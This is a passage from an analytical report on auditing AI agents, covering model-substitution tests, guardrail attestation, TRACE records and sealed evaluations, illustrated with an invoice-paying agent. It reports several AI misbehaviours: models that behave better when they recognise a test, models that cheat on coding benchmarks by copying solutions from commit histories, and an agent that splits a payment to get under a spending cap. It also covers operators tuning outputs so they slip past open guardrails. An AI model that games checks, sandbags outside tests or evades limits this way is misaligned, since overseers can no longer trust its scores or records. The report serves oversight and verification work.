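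*DiFR* (2025) tolerates the rounding differences and tests whether they are larger than an honest provider would produce. Using the text and the random seed, it reliably detects a wrong configuration within 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. If each of the invoice agent's tool calls takes 50 tokens, that is 100 to 200 calls, and the result applies to them as a group. A version that also compares the model's internal values can detect small quantization errors from a single token, but the provider has to supply those values.

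The invoice agent's outputs are so short that almost any competent model, shown a 60-euro invoice, would write the same request to pay 60 euros. An auditor who reruns the prompt and gets the same text learns little about which model wrote the original. Cankaya therefore compares internal values, including the probabilities the model assigned to each word, which differ between models even when the text doesn't. The record would have to contain those values, or a hash of them, along with the full prompt. If the model's weights are secret, only the developer or an auditor with special access could do the comparison.

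### Testing a provider from outside

Most customers have no attestation, proof or internal values to check, so they can only send prompts and study the replies. Several teams have tried to detect model substitution this way.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs". These are resellers that give access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell, without documenting where the replies come from. The team found 17 such services in use in 187 research papers. They then tested eight models at each of three services with a fingerprinting tool, which asks a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was a different model from the one on sale. For example, GPT-5 from two of the services most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

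The team also tested the tool on endpoints where they knew which model was running. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest samples and accepted 5% of substituted ones, so chance errors can't explain 11 mismatches. In four of the 11, the match was a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't look like a provider saving money. The known cases included only one pair of closely related models from different versions, so confusion between such models could account for some of these four. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as support for a model's identity, not proof.

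Gemini-2.5-flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. The fingerprint still matched Gemini-2.5-flash at all three, although the match at one was loose. The study didn't establish whether the resellers ran the right model with damaging settings or the fingerprint missed a substitute, but in either case someone relying on the medical answers would get far more wrong ones.

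Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial resellers with 55 questions on mathematics, science, news and geography. They trained a classifier for each of 24 models on replies from the developers' own services, using features such as correctness, the number of reasoning steps and formatting. The classifier for GPT-5 recognised 97% of test replies from the official service. Among the nine resellers that offered GPT-5, it recognised between 89% and 97% of replies from five, 71% from one, and 48%, 35% and 13% from the other three. A low rate may mean that the reseller served a different model. Instructions added by the reseller could also lower the rate, but 13% is hard to explain that way.

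Lin and colleagues also examined the system fingerprint, a label that some services attach to each reply and that usually changes when the underlying model does. In 25-turn conversations with GPT-4o, the official service returned one fingerprint and one of the resellers returned four. A changing fingerprint is a useful warning sign, but the reseller relays the label and could replace it.

A provider trying to avoid detection would make smaller changes, such as quantizing the model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell original models from quantized ones by their text, but accuracy stayed around 50%, the same as guessing. They also tried a statistical test that compares the overall distribution of two sets of replies. When a quantized 70-billion-parameter Llama model supplied a fifth of the replies, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is also its false-alarm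 rate. Comparing word probabilities works better, but in March 2025 four of the eleven providers they surveyed didn't return any. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

Mei and colleagues, whose paper comes from a company called TokenRhythm Technologies, designed their test for substitution of only some of the replies. The auditor sends ordinary user prompts, which are harder to recognise as a test, and runs the claimed model locally to measure how surprising each reply is. For a reply of L tokens the score is

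z = (s₁ + … + s_L − H₁ − … − H_L) / √(v₁ + … + v_L)

where s is the surprise of a token (the negative logarithm of its probability), H is the surprise the model expects at that point, and v is the variance. If a reply's total surprise is 155, the expected total is 120 and the standard deviation is 10, then z is 3.5. The method picks the temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero overall, because an honest provider's settings tend to shift all replies together. It then counts replies with z above 3. The alarm threshold comes from running the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For long replies from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, it is 5 out of 200, so six such replies raise an alarm.

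The table shows how often the test detected substitution when another model supplied 10% of 200 replies sold as Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative of another design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
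| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

Across 26 honest endpoints for two models, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 7%. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes of GPU time. Two earlier tests, which the team adapted to the same conditions for short replies, detected nothing at 10%. The team built the mixtures by combining real replies from the substitutes with replies it generated locally with the claimed model, so the detection rates weren't measured on providers that were actually cheating.

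The main gap, shown in the last row, is that a provider that quietly kept serving the previous release with the developer's settings could pass almost every time. The test also seldom detected 4-bit quantization in short replies or, for Qwen, in long ones. But in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, it flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt. An alarm therefore shows that the replies are unusual for the claimed model under ordinary settings, but the auditor still has to find out why.

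All of these tests assess a provider's service over some period, not a single log entry. If a tenth of the replies come from another model, nobody can tell from the count whether the reply to the 60-euro request was among them. At four requests a day, the invoice agent would also need 50 working days to produce 200 replies. An auditor can reach 200 sooner by sending extra prompts, but the provider might handle those differently. The method of Mei and colleagues also needs the model's weights, so it can't test closed models such as GPT-5.

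### When the model changes between test and use

Suppose the firm tests the invoice agent in March and the disputed payment happens in June. In between, the developer may have fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new examples), or the provider may have quantized it. Either change produces new weights with a new hash. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, an agent's weights, prompts, tools and software versions drift separately, and the weights can change without notice.

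A chain of signed versions can connect the two dates. Each link is a statement that the model with one hash was made from the model with another by a named process, such as quantization to 4 bits. The company that made the change would normally sign the statement, so readers have to take its word for what it did. Schnabl and colleagues have an enclave do the conversion instead. The enclave receives the original weights, quantizes them, hashes both versions and publishes an attestation with the two hashes in a public log. Others can then confirm that one model is a quantized version of the other without seeing either.

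A valid link shows that one model was derived from another, but the derived model can behave differently. In the paper's tests, the model quantized to 4 bits answered 51% of general-knowledge questions correctly in the enclave, against 59% for the higher-precision version on a GPU, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in. The paper treats a test of the quantized model as a valid approximation for the full one. That may be reasonable for small conversions, but the mathematics scores of the two Llama models show that the same conversion can reduce one model's performance without harming another's. Fine-tuning can change behaviour much more, because that is its purpose. A link for fine-tuning could include a hash of the training examples, which would let someone check later which examples were used but not predict their effect.

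A chain of versions also doesn't show which version was in service in June. A provider could sign and log a new version properly and go on serving the old one, or switch early and log the change later. To tell which version was running, the firm would need an attested hash of the weights with each reply. If the hash in June equals the one from March, the weights are the same, even if nobody outside the developer has seen them. If it differs, the chain shows what kind of change came between, and the firm can decide whether to repeat its tests before the agent makes the next payment. With only a name in each entry, a silent update would leave no trace in the record. Outside tests alone can't establish which version was in service. Zhang and colleagues point out that a service which passes during one period may behave differently in the next, and four of the 17 services they identified had shut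 down by the time they wrote.

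## Did the automated safety checks run?

All four entries in the invoice agent's log show "passed" for the account check. That word alone doesn't show which version of the supplier list the harness used, which account number it looked up, or whether a different result would have stopped the payment.

### What a record of a check contains

Engineers call an automated check a guardrail if it can block or change an agent's input, output or tool call. Some guardrails are fixed rules, such as a comparison with a list. Others are language models that judge whether a text is harmful or false. For the 60-euro payment, a useful record of the account check would have five parts:

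| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule and version | Payee's account must be on the supplier list; version 7 of the rule, with a hash of the list |
| Input judged | 60 euros, the supplier's name and account number |
| Verdict | Passed, because the account matched line 12 of the list |
| Time | 09:09:58 |
| Effect on the action | The harness held the payment until the verdict arrived |

If a language model does the judging, the first part also needs the model's name, its instructions and the score at which it blocks something.

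limecloud's *Policy Trace*, a software project's documentation, recommends similar contents, including a hash of the input, the version of the program that applied the rules, and the rules that matched. It advises against storing private prompts or complete inputs unless they are safe to expose. In an Internet-Draft, Farley (2026) proposes a signed receipt that identifies the decision maker, the tool, the result and the time. A receipt with only those four values would show that some payment passed at 09:10, but not that the check had looked at 60 euros or at the right account.

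### Four claims about one check

"We check every payment" can mean at least four things, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The check was configured | The settings in force that day | It crashed on starting and never judged anything |
| It ran | A verdict | It judged the first payment and skipped the other three |
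| It ran on this action | A verdict whose input matches the payment the bank made | It denied the payment, which went out anyway |
| The action could not proceed without it | A gateway or bank that refuses payments without a valid verdict | The rule allows something it shouldn't |

The third claim needs the bank's record because a faulty harness could check one account number and send the money to another. To verify the fourth, an auditor has to know what the software does with a verdict. PyPI's *Hardware-attested MCP runtime* describes a gateway called cMCP, which checks tool calls sent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools. It has three modes. In "enforcing" mode, the gateway blocks a call that breaks a rule. In "advisory" mode, it logs the denial but lets the call proceed. In "silent" mode, it evaluates the rule without logging or blocking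 the call.

In advisory mode, the log could accurately record that the check denied a payment to a fraudster even though the payment went through. Enforcing mode is the default, but the sample configuration in the quick-start instructions uses advisory mode, so a firm that copied the sample and forgot to change the mode would check every payment without blocking any.

If the account check times out, some software lets the payment through so business can continue. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a similar product, requires every component to deny a call when an error occurs and requires an audit record for every decision.

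*Authenticated Workflows* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for tool calls and data retrieval, in which a rule can require cryptographic proof that an earlier step has finished. Under such a rule, the invoice agent's payment tool could reject any call without a signed verdict on the same amount and payee. The fourth claim would then hold as long as the agent had no other way to pay. The paper's software supports nine agent frameworks through adapters of 200 to 500 lines of code.

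### Proving that a guardrail ran

Most of this evidence comes from the operator, who could skip the guardrail and log a pass. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use a secure enclave to let users detect this without seeing the operator's private prompts. The method applies the attestation described earlier to the guardrail instead of the model:

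1. The operator puts a public guardrail inside an open-source wrapper program, which handles everything that enters or leaves the agent, including tool calls where there are any.
2. The enclave loads and measures the wrapper, and the operator then loads the private agent into it. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so its design stays secret.
3. A user sends a message. The wrapper runs the agent and applies the guardrail to produce a response.
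4. The hardware attests to the wrapper, the message and the response in one signed statement, which the user checks against the public source code.

The team built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as the model and an Amazon enclave. Inside the enclave, OpenClaw could reach the model only through a local relay, which applied the guardrail to every input, tool call and output. The team tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a language model that labels messages and replies as safe or unsafe, and Loki is a fact-checker that picks out the claims in a response and searches the web for evidence.

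| Step | In the enclave | Outside it | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Writing the response, same test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Loki check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Writing the response, same test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Signing the statement took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The paper's introduction gives the average overhead as 34%, although these four figures average 30%. Neither average is precise, because in every row the times inside the enclave varied by more than the difference between the two columns. With Loki, the fact-checking itself takes up most of the wait.

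The enclave needs a larger machine because the guardrail's whole software environment has to fit in memory. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one that can run OpenClaw. A month of continuous use would cost about $140 instead of $8. A firm handling payments could easily afford this, but it may put off a hobbyist with a free chatbot.

Jin and colleagues also simulated cheating by changing a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the signed statement 100 times and the response 100 times. Verification failed every time. As with Fernandez's trials, these results mainly show that the team connected the parts correctly.

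A harder problem is that Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave, where the hardware could not measure it. The wrapper called it through OpenRouter, a reseller. The proof shows that the wrapper requested a verdict from Llama Guard 3 and applied the answer, but not that Llama Guard 3 produced that answer. The source code shows which outside services the wrapper uses, and Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust those services. A fixed rule inside the wrapper would avoid this problem.

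The private agent can also undermine the wrapper if it can run commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest letting operators load only text, such as prompts, and not programs. In the version they built as an OpenClaw skill, the agent decides when to offer a proof, and the signed statement covers the response but not the user's message. The proof for an answer like "Yes, that is safe" would therefore remain valid whichever question the answer was paired with.

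The paper mainly warns against interpreting or advertising a proof of guardrail execution as a proof of safety. The guardrail has to be open source for users to check it, so a dishonest operator can study it and look for harmful responses that pass, testing in private on an identical copy as many times as necessary. In the paper's example, a financial news agent gives users false advice with a valid proof attached. Jin and colleagues recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails that the research community regards as best practice, since few users can judge a guardrail from its code.

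For the invoice agent, the response would be the payment request, and the bank could refuse any request without a valid proof. This would do much to establish all four claims for that payment. However, the experiments covered only conversations, and no bank is known to accept such proofs.

### What a recorded pass is worth

Jin and colleagues also measured how often the two guardrails were right. They tested Llama Guard 3 on examples from ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and Loki on answers to knowledge questions from the FacTool-KBQA dataset. The table shows their results converted to error rates.

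| Guardrail | Bad items caught | Good items wrongly flagged | Share of passes that were bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (unsafe content) | 54% | 11% | 13% |
| Loki (false statements) | 81% | 39% | 26% |

Llama Guard 3 missed nearly half of the unsafe content. Loki caught most false statements but also rejected about two in five true ones, and a quarter of the statements it passed were false.

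The last column depends on how common bad items are. The published rates imply that about 23% of the ToxicChat examples were unsafe, which is probably far more than most services see. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 messages are unsafe and the guardrail performs as it did in the test. It blocks 54 of the 100 and misses 46, and it also blocks 1,089 of the 9,900 safe messages. Of the 8,857 messages that pass, 46 are unsafe, so a pass lowers the chance that a message is unsafe from 1% to about 0.5%. That is useful, but much less than "passed safety check" suggests. Only about one in 21 blocked messages is unsafe, so an operator tired of complaints might well switch the guardrail to advisory mode.

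These figures come from one small test of two guardrails that are older than the paper, and newer ones may be more accurate. Neither guardrail was tested on payments or other tool calls, so the rates can't be applied to the invoice agent. Still, the figures show that an auditor who finds "passed" next to a model-based guardrail should ask for its error rates on similar inputs, including inputs designed to get past it.

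Fixed rules avoid this kind of error because they always give the same result for the same input. For example, a rule that compares an amount with 50 euros will always classify 60 euros as higher. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports that the company's toolkit applies such rules before every tool call, typically in less than a millisecond by its own measurements. But fixed rules check only the conditions that someone thought to write down.

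### TRACE and what its fields can carry

The broadest proposal for recording such rules is TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), a format that puts an agent's identity, rules and tool calls into one signed file. OPAQUE, a company that sells software for secure enclaves, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and presented it at the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026. On 25 August the Linux Foundation announced that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE to the foundation, which would govern it independently of any vendor. The backers have a commercial interest in the format's success, and two of them, AMD and Intel, make chips whose signatures the records depend on.

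TRACE mostly combines existing standards. RATS, the architecture in the IETF's *RFC 9334*, defines how a trusted component signs measurements that others can use as evidence about a machine. EAT is a format for packaging that evidence, and EAR is a format for a verifier's conclusion. SLSA describes how software was built, SPIFFE gives programs an identity, and SCITT supplies the public log.

The PyPI page for *TRACE v0.1* includes a sample record for a payments agent. The last column of the table below is inferred from who could know each value.

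| Field | Contents | Standard | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| runtime | Type of chip and hash of the loaded software | RATS, EAT | The hardware's signature |
| policy | Hash and version of the rules, and whether they block | None listed | The hardware, if it measured the rules and the mode |
| tool_transcript | Number of tool calls and a hash of their list | MCP | The measured software's own account |
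| model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights | Model inventories | The provider's or operator's statement |
| data_class | A label such as "confidential" | None listed | Whoever assigned the label |
| subject | The agent's identity | SPIFFE | The server that issued the identity |
| build_provenance | Where and how the software was built | SLSA | The build service |
| appraisal | A verifier's conclusion | EAR | The verifier |
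| transparency | Address of an entry in a public log | SCITT | The log |

There are also fields for the format's version, the time of issue and the public key for checking the signature.

The project's page describes each field as "independently verifiable". That is reasonable for the hashes and signatures, but an outsider can't verify that "confidential" was the right label for the data. The sample also names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gives a hash of its weights. A firm that uses Claude through Anthropic's service never has the weights, so it would have to get the hash from Anthropic or do without it. The sample's time of issue converts to June 2025, while the address of its log entry is dated June 2026. This is presumably a slip in an invented example, but a signature over the record would still be valid.

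cMCP, the gateway with the three modes, is the software that TRACE's makers provide as a reference. In an enclave it offers real protection over an ordinary log. Without one, an administrator could swap the rules after their approval, or malicious code could change a verdict in memory. The June description of cMCP mentions only the hash of the rules in the measurement at start-up. *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, a later description, adds the gateway's installed code and configuration. The addition matters because the operator sets the mode in the configuration, and measuring it gives an auditor hardware evidence that the gateway was set to block.

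The gateway can also run without an enclave, so that people can try it on any computer. In that mode, it signs its records but includes no hardware report. IETF's *AIR v1* (2026), a draft format for receipts that each cover one model reply, treats checking the receipt and checking the hardware evidence as separate tasks. An auditor who checks only the receipt is trusting whoever held the signing key.

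Before the launch, a speaker profile of Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, promised proof of "what an AI agent decided, under which policy" that doesn't require trusting the operator (CC Summit, 2026). A month later, in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, Siddique (2026) made the narrower claim that a cMCP record covers which tools the agent called, how the rules decided each call and which set of rules was loaded. He states that attestation does not prove the policy is the right one, and that extending it to the tool's side of the call is future work.

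For the invoice agent, the record would show that the gateway allowed four calls to the payment tool under a known set of rules. It would not show what the bank did with them. cMCP's entries for each call list the tool's name, the class of data and the decision, but not the amount or payee. Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, adds that TRACE does not record a model's internal reasoning or prove that its decisions were correct, safe or lawful. The phrase "what an AI agent decided" therefore overstates what the record shows, though the record is good evidence of what the gateway decided about the calls it received.

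cMCP logs each call as it happens but by default signs one record per session. If an operator shut the gateway down mid-session, the calls up to that point might have no signed record. Operators can configure cMCP to sign a record for each call instead, which seems worth the extra work for payments.

### A 60-euro payment in two halves

Suppose the firm drops the manager's approval and instead gives the gateway a rule that blocks any payment above 50 euros. The agent has an invoice for 60 euros and pays it in two instalments of 30:

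| Time | Payment | Rule | Verdict | Waited for verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | 30 euros | 50 euros at most | passed | yes | bank accepted |
| 09:11 | 30 euros | 50 euros at most | passed | yes | bank accepted |

Every value in the table is true. The check was configured, it ran on both payments, and neither could have gone out without it. An enclave could attest to the rule and the gateway, and a witness could hold the hash. But the supplier, or a fraudster posing as one, still received 60 euros that the firm meant to block. The agent may not have meant to deceive anyone, since a model that learns about the limit may split the payment just to finish its task.

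Kodathala's gateway has the same weakness with calls that are harmless one by one. Limits on single payments are also an obvious thing to build. The introductory example from AgentGuard, which sells spending controls for agents, signs the verdict of a policy with a cap on each call. The firm could write a better rule, but each alternative has its own gap:

| Rule | Second payment of 30 | Remaining problem |
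|---|---|---|
| At most 50 euros per payment | passes | Splitting |
| At most 50 euros per payee per day | blocked | Also blocks two genuine 30-euro invoices; the agent can wait until tomorrow |
| At most 50 euros per invoice number | blocked | The agent can give the second payment another number |

The second and third rules also require the gateway to keep a record of earlier payments. That became harder in July 2026, when a new release of MCP removed sessions from the protocol. Any copy of a gateway can now handle any request, and Siddique notes that no single component observes the whole interaction. If the two payments went to different copies and each copy kept its own total, each total would be 30 euros and both payments would pass. The copies need a shared total, and the record of each check should include the total it used.

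An auditor can find the split later by adding up the payments to each payee, though with cMCP's entries the auditor would have to get the amounts from the bank. If the log also shows a denied payment just before the two that passed, the split is hard to explain as routine.

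## What does a sealed evaluation result show when the evaluation is weak?

The 50-euro rule was too weak for its purpose, and accurate records proved only that the gateway had applied it. The tests a model passes before deployment can have the same problem. The firm with the invoice agent may want to know how the underlying model responds to forged invoices or hidden instructions. The model's developer, or an auditor it pays, runs a test and publishes a score. Outsiders can seldom check that score, because developers keep their weights secret and auditors often keep their questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them.

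### How a test result gets its seal

In June 2025, Schnabl and colleagues proposed Attestable Audits for this situation. An enclave runs the test as well as the model:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the test data.
2. A fresh enclave starts and attests to its software. The developer sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither the model's code nor the test's code can interfere with the rest of the enclave.
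4. The test code returns a single overall score. The enclave signs a statement that this model got this score on this test, publishes it in a public log and shuts down.
5. When a user later sends a prompt, another enclave checks that it has loaded the tested model. It attests to the reply as described earlier and adds the score to the signed statement.

The developer and the auditor can both keep their secrets, and the developer can't report a score that the enclave didn't compute, as long as the signature covers the score. In the paper's text, it does, but in the pseudocode the enclave signs only the hashes of the model and the test and publishes the score separately. A system built exactly from the pseudocode would let someone attach a different score to a valid signature.

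The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model stored at 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three tests. This set-up cost about 48 times as much per token as a GPU and ran more than a hundred times slower. The enclave caused little of the slowdown, since the model produced 1.84 tokens a second inside it and 2.04 on four processor cores without it.

### What has become cheaper since

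Schnabl and colleagues thought a version on GPUs might bring the overhead down to about five times. Later measurements suggest much less. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that enclave mode on NVIDIA's H100 reduced throughput by 4 to 8%, and by less with larger batches and longer inputs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a model with 229 billion weights across newer GPUs in one machine. Enclave mode reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Enclaves are therefore no longer limited to one GPU, as Schnabl and colleagues had noted they were, at least within a single machine.

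Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and the small slowdowns they report depend on careful configuration. Standard software lost 30 to 40% of its speed. They measured only speed, so their results don't address the physical attacks on enclaves described earlier. Still, the slowdown is no longer much of a reason to leave a test unsealed.

Zero-knowledge proofs have also come closer to practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prove a model's test score. The auditor decides what to measure and which values count as a pass, and the developer then publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this commitment, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then computes the score and proves that the committed weights produced it.

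Proving one text of 512 tokens would take an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof would take under half a second. For the larger model, proving a test of 500 such texts one after another would take about 18 hours. The estimates add up measurements of separate operations on synthetic data, so nobody has yet timed a complete proof for a real model.

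The method has two further limits as a safety test. It measures the probability the model assigns to a given text, such as a refusal, which is not quite the same as measuring whether the model would refuse. It also doesn't show which model answers customers later. To verify that, a user would need a proof with each reply. *NanoZK* (2026) works towards this by proving each layer of a model separately, with proofs that total about 83 kilobytes for a 12-layer model.

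### From a score to a claim about safety

If the invoice agent's model refuses 97 of 100 forged invoices in a sealed test, the seal is good evidence that the model scored 97 on that test. The enclave's computation does not establish that the 100 forgeries resemble the ones fraudsters send, that the test code recognised refusals correctly, that the model will behave the same way at work, or that paying three forged invoices in a hundred is acceptable. The firm has to believe all four to conclude that the agent is safe to use.

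The enclave would also sign the result of a test program that always returned 100. Attestable Audits protects against this only in its first step, when the auditor and the regulator agree on the test.

The prototype's results show how little a genuine score can mean. Two of its three tests, which Schnabl and colleagues call safety benchmarks, measure general knowledge and the ability to summarise articles. The third sends the model prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that Jin and colleagues also used for their guardrail. The sealed result was a toxicity rate of 2.4%, or 12 of 500 replies. With so few toxic replies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 4.2% through chance alone. A small language model decided which replies were toxic, so any mistakes it made also affect the score. Only 1.78% of the prompts were jailbreaks, meaning attempts to talk a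 model out of its safety training. That would be about nine in 500, too few to predict reliably how the model responds to people trying to misuse it.

One of the six common claims Zhao lists is "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege", meaning that it detects when another agent has more permissions than its task requires. To check this claim, an auditor needs the version of everything involved, separate results for each source of test data, a comparison with a trivial method, and a rerun under fixed conditions. Even with all of these, the auditor cannot tell whether the result carries over to a new deployment.

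### What a genuine pass is worth

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 200 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and that a test catches 60% of the unsafe models and wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. Then 80 unsafe and 760 safe models pass. Even if a seal proves that all 840 passes are genuine, 80 of those models, or 9.5%, are unsafe.

Without a seal, developers can lie. If they report half of all failures as passes, another 60 unsafe and 20 safe models join those that passed. Now 140 out of 920, or 15.2%, are unsafe. In general, the share of unsafe models among reported passes is

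u(1 − d + rd) / [u(1 − d + rd) + (1 − u)(1 − f + rf)]

where u is the share of models that are unsafe, d the share of those that the test catches, f the share of safe models that it fails, and r the share of failures that developers report as passes. The table compares this test with a better one that catches 95% of the unsafe models.

| | Half of failures reported as passes | All results genuine |
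|---|---|---|
| Test catches 60% | 15.2% unsafe | 9.5% unsafe |
| Test catches 95% | 11.9% unsafe | 1.3% unsafe |

Sealing the weaker test's results lowers the chance that a model reported as passing is unsafe from 15.2% to 9.5%, and cryptography cannot lower it further. The better test brings it down to 1.3%, but only if the results are genuine. When developers lie about half the failures, most of the better test's benefit disappears. A seal is therefore more useful on a good test than on a bad one. If a test fails only 5% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones, a genuine pass leaves the chance at 20%, the same as before the test.

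Nobody knows the real values of u or d for current models. Each weakness below matters because it changes d or f, or makes them impossible to determine.

### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs from which Dai and colleagues took some of their tasks, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved reliably. OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% the checks were so narrow that they could reject a correct solution. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because problems that a good model keeps failing are more likely to be faulty. But the audit found 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the 500 in the set are flawed.

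OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation within months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's audit of the full set, found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, for instance because the checks required parts of the program to have specific names that the task never mentioned.

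Faults like these lower scores, while contamination, where a model has seen the problems or their solutions in training, raises them. OpenAI found contamination in SWE-bench Verified as well. A score that is too low can be the more dangerous error if a developer's safety case, its argument that a system is safe, depends on the model not yet being able to do something harmful. If 30% of the tasks in such a test had no acceptable solution, a model that solved all the others would score 70%, and a regulator who had set an alarm threshold of 75% would get no warning. OpenAI uses capability measurements in its own safety decisions and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

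Sealing a result doesn't correct faulty questions in the test, but the hash of the test identifies the version used, so once somebody finds the faults, everyone can tell which published scores they affect. Sealing helps more directly against contamination. If the developer commits to the weights before the auditor writes the questions, the model can't have trained on them. An enclave can then keep the questions secret so they can be used to test the next model. Neither measure helps if the new questions closely resemble old ones the model has already seen.

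### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it notices that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how often models took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user. Training against such actions reduced o3's rate from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

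Suppose, in the invented example, that half of the unsafe models the test would have caught recognise the test and behave well. The test now catches 30% of unsafe models instead of 60%, and 140 of the 900 models that pass (15.6%) are unsafe. That is slightly worse than the 15.2% when there is no seal and half of the failures are misreported as passes, even though every sealed result is genuine.

An attestation would show that the tested and deployed models have the same weights. This rules out a developer submitting a specially prepared model for the test, but here the same weights behave differently in the test and in deployment. Records of real work could help somewhat. With the firm's permission, an auditor could sample requests from the invoice agent's sealed log and mix test cases among them. The test would be harder for the model to recognise because most of the prompts would be real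 requests. If the log includes attested replies, the auditor could also compare the model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in deployment.

### Scores earned by cheating

A model can also get a high score without doing the task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes to the code. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, had a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Cheating changed the model's score, and METR didn't consider the figures robust.

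How much cheating changes a score depends on a decision by the tester. Here are three ways to score a model that solves 55 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 15 and fails 30:

| Treatment of the 15 tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Count as solved | 70% |
| Leave out | 65% |
| Count as failed | 55% |

An enclave would sign any of these. If the rule is part of the test code, its hash at least prevents the auditor from choosing a rule after seeing the results. But no rule works unless somebody detects the cheating, which usually requires reading what the model did. In Attestable Audits, only the overall score leaves the enclave. This helps keep the weights and questions secret, but it also hides any cheating.

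A better design would have the enclave compute a Merkle root over the full transcripts, sign the root together with the score, and store the transcripts encrypted. An auditor who suspected cheating could then request some of the transcripts and check that nobody had altered them since the test. The sandbox can't replace this audit, because an agent can copy a solution from a project's history without leaving the test or interfering with the enclave.

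### One number for several tests

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, test methods for auditing agents. One part concerns over-privilege. The invoice agent, for example, would have too many permissions if it could also delete suppliers from the list. Each method reads an agent's configuration and flags the permissions that its task doesn't need. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. There are 1,187 configurations from six sources. Zhao, the lead author of both works, published these results from a rerun:

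| Source | Scanner with five rules | Flag every permission |
|---|---|---|
| crewai | 0.448 | 0.388 |
| n8n | 0.411 | 0.154 |
| mcp | 0.644 | 0.654 |
| injecagent | 0.961 | 0.750 |
| sweagent | 0.570 | 0.574 |
| synthetic | 0.842 | 0.763 |
| All together | 0.654 | 0.601 |

The overall score is 0.654, but scores on the six sources range from 0.411 to 0.961. On two of them, the scanner did slightly worse than flagging everything would. An operator whose agents resembled the n8n configurations would get far less from the scanner than the overall score suggests.

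Even the 0.961 is suspect, because in the injecagent configurations the permission that the task needs always comes first in the list. A rule based only on position found all 510 unnecessary permissions with no false alarms. That rule would be useless for an agent whose permissions were in a different order, so a high score on this source may reflect how the data was assembled. Zhao and colleagues point out that a pooled score would have hidden this problem.

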